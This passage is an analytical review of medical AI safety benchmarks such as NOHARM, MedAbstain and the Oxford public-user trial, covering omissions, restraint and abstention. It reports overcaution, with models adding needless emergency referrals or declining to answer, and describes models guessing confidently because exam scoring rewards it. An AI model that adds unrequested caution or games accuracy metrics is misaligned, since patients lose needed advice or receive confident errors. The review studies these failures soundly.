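One of the paper's examples is a simple urinary infection. The appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Prescribing opioids for the pain or sending the patient to the emergency department counts as inappropriate, so a model that adds emergency referral just to be safe makes an error, although many people would call that caution.

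The model under test is not shown the list. According to the instructions for ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the public ranking that includes NOHARM, the model receives the case and writes a plan in ordinary prose. Other language models then pick out the actions in the plan and match them to the list. In the 2026 version, their judgments agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

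### Scoring one case

Suppose that a man fainted and his throat swelled after a wasp sting last month, and his family doctor asks an allergist what to do next. An invented list for this case has six actions:

| Action | Rating | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe an adrenaline auto-injector | 9 | Leaving it out (severe) |
| Refer him for venom allergy testing | 8 | Leaving it out (moderate) |
| Measure tryptase, a blood marker of one risk factor | 7 | Leaving it out (mild) |
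| Prescribe a daily antihistamine | 5 | None |
| Test for dozens of food allergies | 3 | Recommending it (mild) |
| Prescribe steroid tablets all summer | 2 | Recommending it (moderate) |

The December 2025 version of NOHARM has three scores. Safety depends on the errors in a plan, weighted by severity:

harm points = mild errors + 5 × moderate errors + 25 × severe errors

The fewer the harm points, the higher the Safety score. The other two scores describe what the plan contains. In simplified form, they are:

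Completeness = appropriate actions recommended / all appropriate actions

Restraint = appropriate actions recommended / all actions recommended

The table below shows how four possible plans for the man with the wasp allergy would score. The column of right decisions excludes the decision about the antihistamine, because neither recommending it nor omitting it is an error.

| Plan | Right decisions | Harm points | Completeness | Restraint |
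|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: referral and tryptase | 4 of 5 | 25 | 67% | 100% |
| Long: all three appropriate actions, antihistamine, food tests | 4 of 5 | 1 | 100% | 60% |
| All six actions | 3 of 5 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| Nothing | 2 of 5 | 31 | 0% | undefined |

The short and long plans each contain four right decisions out of five, so their accuracy scores are equal. But the short plan omits the drug that could save the man's life if he is stung again, while the long plan only adds some unnecessary tests. Scoring on Restraint alone would rank the dangerous short plan higher.

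### The results of December 2025

The December 2025 version tested 31 language models on the 100 cases. Up to 22.2% of a model's plans contained a potentially severe error. Most of the severe errors (76.6%) were omissions of something vital, as in the short plan above, rather than dangerous recommendations.

Safety scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.64 with scores on two general benchmarks. Models with more general ability are therefore usually safer, which fits OpenAI's view that the different qualities improve together. But squaring the correlations shows that general ability accounts for only 37% to 41% of the variation in Safety scores. Some of the rest is probably noise, because a test with 100 cases can't measure Safety exactly, so the true correlations may be a little higher.

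### Why both too little and too much restraint are unsafe

Across the 31 models, Restraint and Completeness had a correlation of −0.69. This is partly expected from their definitions, because a model that writes longer plans will include more of what the patient needs and more that is doubtful or wrong.

Safety followed an inverted U as Restraint increased. The safest models had middling Restraint, and those with the least or most were less safe.

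A model could rank all possible actions by how likely each is to be appropriate, then add them to its plan one at a time, starting with the most likely. The first few would nearly all be things the patient needs, so adding them would prevent omissions and raise Safety. Further down the ranking, more of the additions would be mistakes, and eventually the expected harm of adding another action would exceed its expected benefit.

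The probability above which a model should recommend an action follows the same rule as the threshold for sending patients to emergency care, with an omission in place of a missed emergency and an inappropriate recommendation in place of a false alarm. If leaving an action out could be a severe error (25 points) and recommending it only a mild one (1 point), the model should recommend it whenever the chance that it is appropriate is above 1/26, about 4%. With the severities reversed, the threshold is 25/26, about 96%. A model should therefore suggest a simple blood test for a deadly disease on a slight suspicion, but should be nearly certain before it suggests a drug that could kill. A model that follows a general instruction to be cautious, or to be thorough, will make the wrong choice in one of these cases.

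Wu and colleagues also used prompts to change how much a model recommends. Prompting for more recommendations made GPT-5 safer but Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe. The inverted U can explain both results if GPT-5 started on the overcautious side of the peak and Gemini 2.5 Flash started at the peak or beyond it.

The prompting result is better evidence of cause and effect than the curve across the 31 models. Models that differ in Restraint also differ in knowledge, training and writing style, whereas a new prompt leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. But the prompting result covers only two models and can't show where the peak lies for any other model.

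The 2026 version has a similar result with more systems. Prompts that encouraged complete recommendations raised the overall scores of general language models but lowered those of specialized clinical tools, which had made fewer severe errors to begin with. That version's overall score penalizes long answers, so some of the drop may be due to length rather than harm.

Low Restraint isn't always dangerous, because actions of uncertain value lower Restraint without adding harm points. In the wasp case, dropping the antihistamine from the long plan would raise its Restraint from 60% to 75% and leave its harm points at 1.

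### Counting cases and counting errors

In the December 2025 version, the adviser that recommends nothing made 29 severe errors. Its "number needed to harm" was 3.5, meaning that one in every 3.5 cases, or about 29%, had potential for severe harm. The worst language model's rate was 22.2%. But the adviser that recommends nothing did not have the highest total number of severe errors.

Both rankings can be right because an adviser that recommends nothing makes only errors of omission. It made 29 such errors in about 29 cases, or roughly one per case. A language model usually avoids some of those omissions, so it puts fewer patients at risk, but it can make several severe errors in the same plan.

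For example, suppose that four patients urgently need a drug. Doing nothing would count as four severe errors, one per patient, and would endanger all four. A model prescribes the drug for three of them, but for the fourth it omits the drug and recommends four dangerous treatments. The model makes five severe errors but endangers only one patient.

The count by case better indicates how many patients are at risk. The total number of errors matters more to a doctor who checks the plans, because the doctor has to catch each one.

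### What changed in the 2026 version

The 2026 version adds ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Specialists chose changes that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the variants, so some errors depend on details that should not matter.

The researchers ran 45 language models, but their main results cover 20 of them and four clinical tools. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they look up relevant documents before they answer.

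| | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 cases | 100 cases and 1,000 variants |
| Systems in the main results | 31 language models | 20 language models, 4 clinical tools |
| Weights for mild, moderate and severe errors | 1, 5, 25 | 1, 8, 24 |
| Highest share of cases with potential severe harm | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| The same share for recommending nothing | about 29% | 37% |
| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | more than 80% |

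The scoring must have changed between the two versions, because an adviser that recommends nothing gives the same advice in both, yet its rate rose from about 29% to 37%. Percentages from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and the rise from 22.2% to 24.6% doesn't show that models have become more dangerous.

In the 2026 version, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. Omissions made up a larger share of the severe errors in weaker models than in stronger ones.

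The main score in this version is a severity-weighted F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision resembles Restraint, and recall resembles Completeness, but both now give more weight to actions where a mistake would be more severe. Actions of uncertain value count a third as much as mild errors. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the man with the wasp allergy, the long plan has a precision of 96% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 98%. The short plan has perfect precision, but its recall is only 27% because the missing auto-injector accounts for most of the recall weighting. Its F1 would be 43%, but a further rule sets it to zero because the plan contains a severe error. NOHARM has thus gone back to a single headline score, but sympathy and clear explanations can't offset a missing auto-injector in this score.

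### General models against clinical tools

The clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, and as a group they beat the four best general models. Their makers have advertised this. AMBOSS reports an F1 of 86.15% for its tool LiSA. Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, writes that his company's tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Medscape announced a score of 88.6% for its model, above the best published competitor's 86.2%. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four tools they tested, so small differences among the top scores may mean little.

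A 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* concluded the opposite, that general models do better than clinical tools on popular medical benchmarks. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski reports that OpenEvidence, which makes one of the tools, called the benchmarks unreliable, partly because models had already seen the questions (contamination). Peer reviewers had raised a similar problem, according to JMIR, and the researchers responded by adding 100 real questions from physicians. Other physicians ranked the answers without knowing which system had written them. One critic told JMIR that such rankings would favor general models because they write more fluently.

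NOHARM is partly protected against contamination because the researchers keep some of the test private. They deliberately trained two models on the public cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed that gap. NOHARM also scores answers against a list of actions, with no points for fluent writing, so the clinical tools' lead on NOHARM and the general models' lead elsewhere may both be real. The NOHARM result is more relevant to harm, but it covers only four tools.

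### Doctors with and without a model

In the December 2025 version, the researchers compared the models with ten generalist physicians, and the best models had higher Safety scores than the physicians did. The group of physicians was small, and the comparison did not show whether doctors would do better with a model's help.

The 2026 version includes a randomized study of this with 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases. For two, they could use conventional resources such as internet searches and medical reference works, but no AI. For another two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the last two they could use anything. The order varied between physicians, and the same graders scored all 606 plans against the same lists.

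Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. The gap was larger between plans written with AI and plans written without it, but that comparison was not randomized. Better physicians may have been more willing to use AI, or physicians may have used it more often for certain kinds of cases.

Even with AI, the physicians scored below the best models working alone. They often left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Had they included these, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the model's own. Physicians who used the chat sent a median of one message per case, and sending more messages did not predict a better plan.

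Some of the physicians' apparent omissions may come from the way doctors write. A doctor who refers a patient to a cardiologist may assume someone will do an electrocardiogram and not mention it, whereas a model is likely to list it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may count an implied action as an omission. This probably exaggerates the gap between physicians and models. It matters less for the comparison between physicians with and without AI, although a doctor who has just read a model's long list may also write more down.

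A second model can also check the first. If two models each miss a vital action in 10% of cases, and their misses are independent, both will miss it in only 1%. But models learn from similar material and tend to miss similar things, so the gain is smaller. In the December 2025 version, combinations of different models caused less potential harm than single models. The 2026 version tested three arrangements: a model that revises its own plan, a chain in which another model revises it, and a group whose plans one model merges. Some arrangements helped, but careless combinations could do worse than their best member alone. GPT-5.5 wrote the final plan in the three best setups, so the choice of the last model seems to matter a lot.

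### How well the argument holds up

The finding that omissions cause most of the severe harm depends partly on how NOHARM counts harm. Graders can detect every omission of a listed action, but they can detect a harmful recommendation only if it matches something on the list. A dangerous treatment that nobody had thought of would not count against the model. NOHARM therefore probably undercounts harmful recommendations, although the researchers did ask the eight models for bad ideas as well as good ones.

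Relying on models to draft the list also has the opposite effect, because an appropriate action that none of the eight models proposed is probably missing from it, and a model that fails to recommend that action would not be charged with an omission. Physicians checked that the 4,249 actions were plausible, which would remove implausible actions but not add missing ones. The models that drafted the list also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may increasingly suggest actions it doesn't cover. It is hard to say which bias is larger, but the omission share would fall from 80% to 50% only if the true number of severe harmful recommendations were four times the number NOHARM found, which seems unlikely.

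*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark, also provides some outside evidence on omissions, whose harm it rates from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 received a 4, while DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemini and Opus each received a 1. In a control scenario, GPT-5.2 received a 0. A model that is thorough on one topic can therefore leave out a great deal on another.

The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or the burden on the health system. An unnecessary scan may add nothing to a plan's harm points, even though it costs money and delays another patient's scan. Long plans therefore score better than a hospital or an insurer would rate them. If cost and burden counted, the safest level of Restraint would probably be higher than the one NOHARM found.

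The severity weights are also a matter of choice. Under the December 2025 weights, four moderate errors add up to 20 points, less than the 25 for one severe error. Under the 2026 weights, they add up to 32 points, more than the 24 for a severe error, so the ranking of the two plans reverses. The researchers chose the newer weights because they gave stable rankings, but that stability doesn't show how much worse a severe injury is than a moderate one. The most important results don't depend on the weights, because the share of cases with a severe error and the share of severe errors that are omissions are calculated from simple counts.

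Treating actions as independent is a more serious simplification. A blood thinner may be right for a stroke patient once a scan has ruled out bleeding, but giving it before the scan could kill the patient. A plan that omits the scan and recommends the drug makes one dangerous mistake, but rating each action separately would count a missing scan and a correct prescription. NOHARM's raters could mark some actions as alternatives or as dependent on each other, but the researchers say their rules are still simpler than real care.

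The cases also limit the results, because they are doctors' questions about outpatients and most are puzzling but not urgent. In an emergency department, both kinds of error might be more common and more severe. Members of the public ask different questions and describe their symptoms less precisely. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. That range overlaps with NOHARM's, but the two studies define harm differently. The NOHARM researchers also looked for clinically significant cases and dropped any that a specialist rejected, so a rate of 24.6% on NOHARM doesn't measure how often a model would endanger patients in an ordinary clinic.

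*No-Harm-Jury* raises the practical objection that NOHARM is hard to scale up because it relies on physicians' annotations. It proposes that a jury of language models judge harm instead. This would make it cheaper to cover new topics, but models that share a blind spot could all approve the same omission. NOHARM already has models grade each plan and uses physicians only to decide what a good plan contains, which seems a better use of their time.

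Like other harm ratings, NOHARM's are hypothetical, and the researchers say that their rates don't estimate how often harm occurs in real care. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, applies the same caution to recent studies, mostly of written cases, in which models matched or beat doctors. In practice, a doctor who reads a model's plan may reject a dangerous drug or add a missing test. Omissions are harder to spot, so doctors would probably miss more of them. If so, omissions deserve at least as much emphasis in practice as NOHARM gives them.

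NOHARM also doesn't score expressed uncertainty. A model might leave out the auto-injector but say it isn't sure how to protect the man from another sting, which would prompt many doctors to check. Its plan would still get a zero, as would a plan with the same severe error that the model called complete.

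## The view that a model should decline to answer when unsure

Like NOHARM, exam-style benchmarks give no credit for expressed doubt. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Some researchers argue that this scoring leads models to guess, and that a model should instead decline to answer when its chance of being right is too low.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, start in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns a model can learn, so it can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument isn't specific to medicine, but rare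 medical facts, such as the dose of a drug for an unusual disease, probably cause the same problem.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but most benchmarks reward guessing because they don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader awards only 1 or 0, and always 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best choice, however low the model's confidence in its answer.

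Scoring by accuracy alone can rank a model that guesses above one that declines to answer when unsure. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions. The first declines to answer the other 200, while the second guesses and gets 50 of them right by chance. The second model scores 85% and the first 80%, even though the second gave 150 wrong answers and the first gave none.

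Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked give no credit for "I don't know". None of the ten is medical, but MedQA and MedMCQA use the same kind of scoring. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*), adds an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, but it still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

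Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which comes from solving the earlier threshold formula for the penalty. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Penalties are an old idea, but stating them to the model is newer, and it matters because the confidence a model should require before answering depends on the penalty. Once the questions stated the scoring, GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini.

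Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations in GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

The proof shows which behaviour earns the most points, but not that pursuing those points made today's models guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is that human raters, whose preferences developers use in training, tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The other is a mathematical result that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by looking up a fixed list of facts and saying "I don't know"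 to everything else, though it would be of limited use as a chatbot. The incentive to guess also can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, argues that better models won't eliminate the problem, because some questions have no available answer however capable the model is. That seems especially true in medicine, where a patient's message often leaves out the fact that would settle the diagnosis.

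### Tests of whether models know their limits

In medicine, the argument concerns metacognition, meaning here a model's ability to judge its own knowledge. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with expert-level exam scores often fail to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The models also have trouble adjusting their confidence and noticing when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, and ordinary exam scores can't reveal any of these faults.

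*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) argues against treating metacognition as one ability. It reanalyses MetaMedQA, the 1,373-question test behind this debate, with GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5. It distinguishes being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, noticing that the right option is missing, recognising that a question has no known answer, and abstaining. A model could be good at one and bad at another. For example, it might report 40% confidence and still pick an option. A poor result on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks metacognition altogether.

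### How MedAbstain works

MedAbstain concentrates on the last of those abilities. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, took 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from a private question bank owned by AMBOSS. They made four versions of each question:

- the original
- the original with an extra option to abstain
- the question with a key fact removed
- the question with a key fact removed and the option to abstain

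To remove a fact, GPT-4.1 mini listed the important facts in the question, chose the one whose loss would most hinder a correct answer, and rewrote the question without it. The correct option stayed the same. The researchers then recorded each model's choice and the probability it gave each option.

They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns the probabilities into a shortlist called a prediction set. The aim here is 90% coverage, meaning that the set should contain the right answer for at least 90% of questions. It works in three steps:

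1. Set aside 30% of the questions, and note how much probability the model gave to the right answer in each.
2. Find the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach.
3. For every remaining question, list all the options whose probability reaches the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.08 and a question describes a man with sudden chest pain whose blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other.

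| Option | Probability | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 0.55 | Yes |
| Heart attack | 0.25 | Yes |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.12 | Yes |
| Inflammation around the heart | 0.05 | No |
| Acid reflux | 0.03 | No |

The prediction set has three options. Without the blood pressure reading, the probabilities might even out to 0.30, 0.35, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. All five options would then reach the cut-off, so the set would rule none out. Larger sets indicate more uncertainty. The 90% is an average over many questions, so it doesn't mean this set has a 90% chance of containing the answer.

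The size of the set also depends on the method. Machcha and colleagues used a second method that adds up the options' probabilities, starting with the most likely. On the original MedQA questions, GPT-4.1's sets averaged 1.9 options with the method above and 4.5 with the second, so it's hard to tell from them how uncertain GPT-4.1 was.

### What MedAbstain found

The table shows the percentage of MedQA questions that four of the models answered correctly, with the percentage on which they abstained in brackets. The models answered directly, without seeing any worked examples.

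| Model | Original | Option to abstain | Fact removed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1 | 80.0 (0) | 69.1 | 65.1 (0) |
| Phi-4 | 69.1 | 67.0 (1.3) | 54.5 | 51.6 (3.3) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1 | 54.8 (13.1) | 47.7 | 39.9 (21.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3 | 38.1 (38.2) | 42.8 | 25.0 (48.9) |

GPT-4.1 got about 35% of the questions wrong when a key fact was missing, yet its reported abstention rate was zero, as were those of the other three GPT models in the study. These zeros deserve some caution because GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 41.0% when the researchers added the option to abstain, even though it reportedly never chose that option. The extra option may have distracted the model, or the researchers' software may have missed some abstentions.

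Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering the option to abstain affects models more than removing facts does. This holds for Qwen2.5-7B, whose average prediction set grew from 3.3 options to 4.6 with the option to abstain, but only to 3.7 with a fact removed. Some of the growth to 4.6 is automatic, because the extra option raises the maximum set size. The two strongest models in the table show the opposite pattern. GPT-4.1's sets grew from 1.9 to 2.0 with the option to abstain and to 2.7 with a fact removed, and Phi-4's grew from 2.1 to 2.5 and 2.7, respectively.

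The abstention rates support the researchers' concern more clearly. When these four models were allowed to abstain, removing a key fact raised their abstention rates by at most 11 percentage points. The models mostly kept answering, even though many of the questions had become much harder to answer.

Human annotators checked 49 of the altered questions for the Qwen models and judged that an expert would abstain on 38. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%), and on 2 others that the annotators thought an expert could answer. The sample is small, but failing to abstain this often is a serious problem.

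Larger models didn't abstain more reliably. With both changes, the five Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest, abstained on 9%, 12%, 27%, 49% and 21% of MedQA questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to most models, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate from 49% to 71%, while its share of correct answers fell from 25% to 14%.

The test of step-by-step reasoning is weak. The researchers asked the model to explain its reasoning, then told it, "You only need to output the option", and scored a single answer token. They also report that Qwen's "thinking" mode slightly reduces abstention. But for ten of the eleven Qwen models, the listed thinking-mode accuracy on the original AMBOSS questions equals the average of that model's accuracy with and without worked examples, so those figures may not come from separate runs.

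MedAbstain's standard prompt also tells the model that one option is correct and asks for its "best effort", much like the exam setting that Kalai and colleagues criticise. MedAbstain shows that models rarely decline to answer under such instructions, but it doesn't show what they would do if the prompt stated a penalty for mistakes. The models it tested date from spring 2025 or earlier.

### Uncertainty early in a case

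MedAbstain removes facts artificially, but most real cases begin with facts missing. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages. Early on, they had to give a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Later questions covered tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Each model completed every case three times, and medical students scored the 16,254 responses.

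The models were much better at the end of a case than at the beginning. According to *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, a summary of the study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, all of them named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but their failure rates on differential diagnosis were often above 80%.

The scoring method makes the gap between the two figures look larger than it is. Models had to select every correct option, and any missing or extra choice counted as a failure, so, as Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* points out, there was no partial credit. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸) and fails 83% of the time. When Rao and colleagues used a less strict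 measure of accuracy, the gap between differential and final diagnosis was still large, at about 21 percentage points.

The researchers conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open while models settle too early on one answer. That would support teaching models to express doubt, but the failure rate can't establish that models settle too early, because a model fails by listing too many conditions as well as too few. The study also gave models no option to abstain. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the results may understate what the models can do.

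Doctors also find the early stages of a case hard. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an April 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues of 76 emergency department cases. At the first assessment, a language model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. The model's lead was largest when the least information was available. A model can therefore be least accurate early in a case and still be more accurate than the doctor, so patients might get a worse answer if it abstained then.

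### The cost of withheld answers

Every rule for abstaining withholds some right answers. Take a model that is perfectly calibrated and answers 100 invented questions:

- 40 answers at 95% confidence, of which 38 are right
- 30 answers at 80%, of which 24 are right
- 20 answers at 60%, of which 12 are right
- 10 answers at 30%, of which 3 are right

The table compares answering every question with answering only when confidence meets a cut-off, for two cut-offs. Coverage here means the share of questions the model answers, which differs from its meaning in conformal prediction. Accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. The last three columns give the total score when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0, 1 or 9.

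| Answer when confidence is | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Lose 0 | Lose 1 | Lose 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at any level | 100% | 77 | 23 | 77% | 77 | 54 | −130 |
| above 50% | 90% | 74 | 16 | 82% | 74 | 58 | −70 |
| above 90% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 95% | 38 | 36 | 20 |

Each scoring rule favours a different policy, and ordinary exam scoring favours the one with the most errors. Compared with the 50% cut-off, the higher cut-off removes 14 wrong answers but also 36 right ones. That's worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. A developer who reports only the higher cut-off's 95% accuracy makes it look excellent by leaving out the right answers lost.

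Real models are less well calibrated, so they give up more right answers for each wrong answer they avoid. When Qwen2.5-7B had the option to abstain on MedQA, its wrong answers fell from 46% of all questions to 24%, but its right answers also fell, from 54% to 38%. It got 62% of the questions it still answered right. Abstaining at random would have left that figure at about 54%, so its choice of when to abstain was only somewhat better than chance.

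The calculation also scores abstaining at zero, which is a poor assumption for a patient who is alone at night, has no insurance or lives hours from a clinic. Let a be the value of what happens to the patient after the model declines, on the scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs k. The model should then answer when

c > (k + a)/(k + 1),

where c is its confidence. With k = 9 and a = 0, the threshold is 90%, as before. If declining leaves the patient worse off by 4 points, a is −4 and the threshold drops to 50%. If a good doctor is free in the next room, a might be 0.5, and the threshold rises to 95%. The same model with the same confidence should therefore answer some people and not others, but it often won't know which kind of person is asking.

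Supporters of abstention reasonably reply that a model can decline to name a diagnosis and still help. It might be uncertain whether a patient's swollen calf contains a clot, but confident that someone should examine the leg that day. Withholding that advice would be an omission error.

### Asking the patient instead

On a multiple-choice test, a model must either pick an option or abstain, but when giving advice it can be sure of some parts and unsure of others. It might be sure that a patient should stop taking a drug, fairly sure why the drug caused a rash, and unsure what to prescribe instead. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedging, omitted details and questions, and treats all errors as equally serious. Machcha and colleagues say that their method may not carry over to open-ended advice, because conformal prediction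 as they use it needs a fixed list of options.

The most important omission seems to be asking questions. When a key fact is missing, a good doctor usually asks for it first. MedAbstain's annotators marked abstention as right if a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests, but the models could only abstain. In the invented case of chest pain, asking "Is your blood pressure the same in both arms?" would help more in finding the tear than guessing or saying "I don't know".

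MedAbstain's results give a rough estimate of how much a model could gain by asking for missing information. GPT-4.1 answered 82% of the original MedQA questions correctly and 69% of those with a key fact removed. If it had asked for that fact and received it every time, its accuracy could have risen by up to 13 percentage points without withholding any answers. Abstaining would have prevented errors but not produced more correct answers. Binary scoring gives no credit for asking or abstaining.

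Thirteen points is an upper limit, because the model has to recognise which fact is missing and the patient has to know that fact. Few people with chest pain can measure their blood pressure in both arms, and nobody with chest pain should delay getting help to try. The model would do better to tell the man to call an ambulance at once and leave the blood pressure question to the crew.

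## The view that only tests with real users show whether advice is safe

In the benchmarks described so far, a physician or an exam writer has already decided which facts matter and written them down, or has fixed the conversation up to the model's reply. Real patients have to decide for themselves what to mention, usually without knowing which of their symptoms are important. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap" and argues that scores on ready-made cases are weak evidence of how a model will handle a real consultation.

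A group at Oxford goes further and argues that developers should test chatbots on members of the public before releasing them, because advice helps only if the person who gets it understands it and acts on it. The best evidence for this view is the group's own trial. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports it.

### The Oxford trial

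The researchers wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and included some irrelevant details in each. Three doctors revised every scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

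The team recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The team collected 600 responses from each group and counted the conditions in a response as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

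The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The table compares the results, with the control group's score for naming conditions taken from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

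Chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group did. They were significantly less likely to name a relevant condition; the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

Bean and colleagues say in their summary of the trial that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. That is too strong for the decision that matters most to safety, where to seek care, because the groups did about equally well on it. The difference in naming conditions may also come partly from how people search. Someone who looks up symptoms on a website reads the names of diseases, while a chatbot user may just accept the advice to see a GP. The trial is good evidence that these chatbots didn't help people, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

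The models could also give only limited help on where to seek care, since on their own they were right only 56.3% of the time. That is close to the low end of the range that Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) found in their review of 19 studies, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. Language models made the right decision in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%.

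### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the model named one and how much afterwards.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one to the user | Right course of action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

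On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. Part of this drop came from users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

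In the scenario about bleeding around the brain, one user stressed that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot correctly advised emergency care. Another didn't mention how it started, and the chatbot suggested lying down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, though StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, concedes that it may seem unfair to blame a chatbot for information it never received. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, says that clinicians learn to turn a patient's story into a standard summary, and that models do well when they receive one.

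The models made some of the errors themselves. In two conversations, the model went wrong by focusing on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, it recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

The second loss was larger. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but no more than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The NOHARM researchers also found that doctors often left out good recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them.

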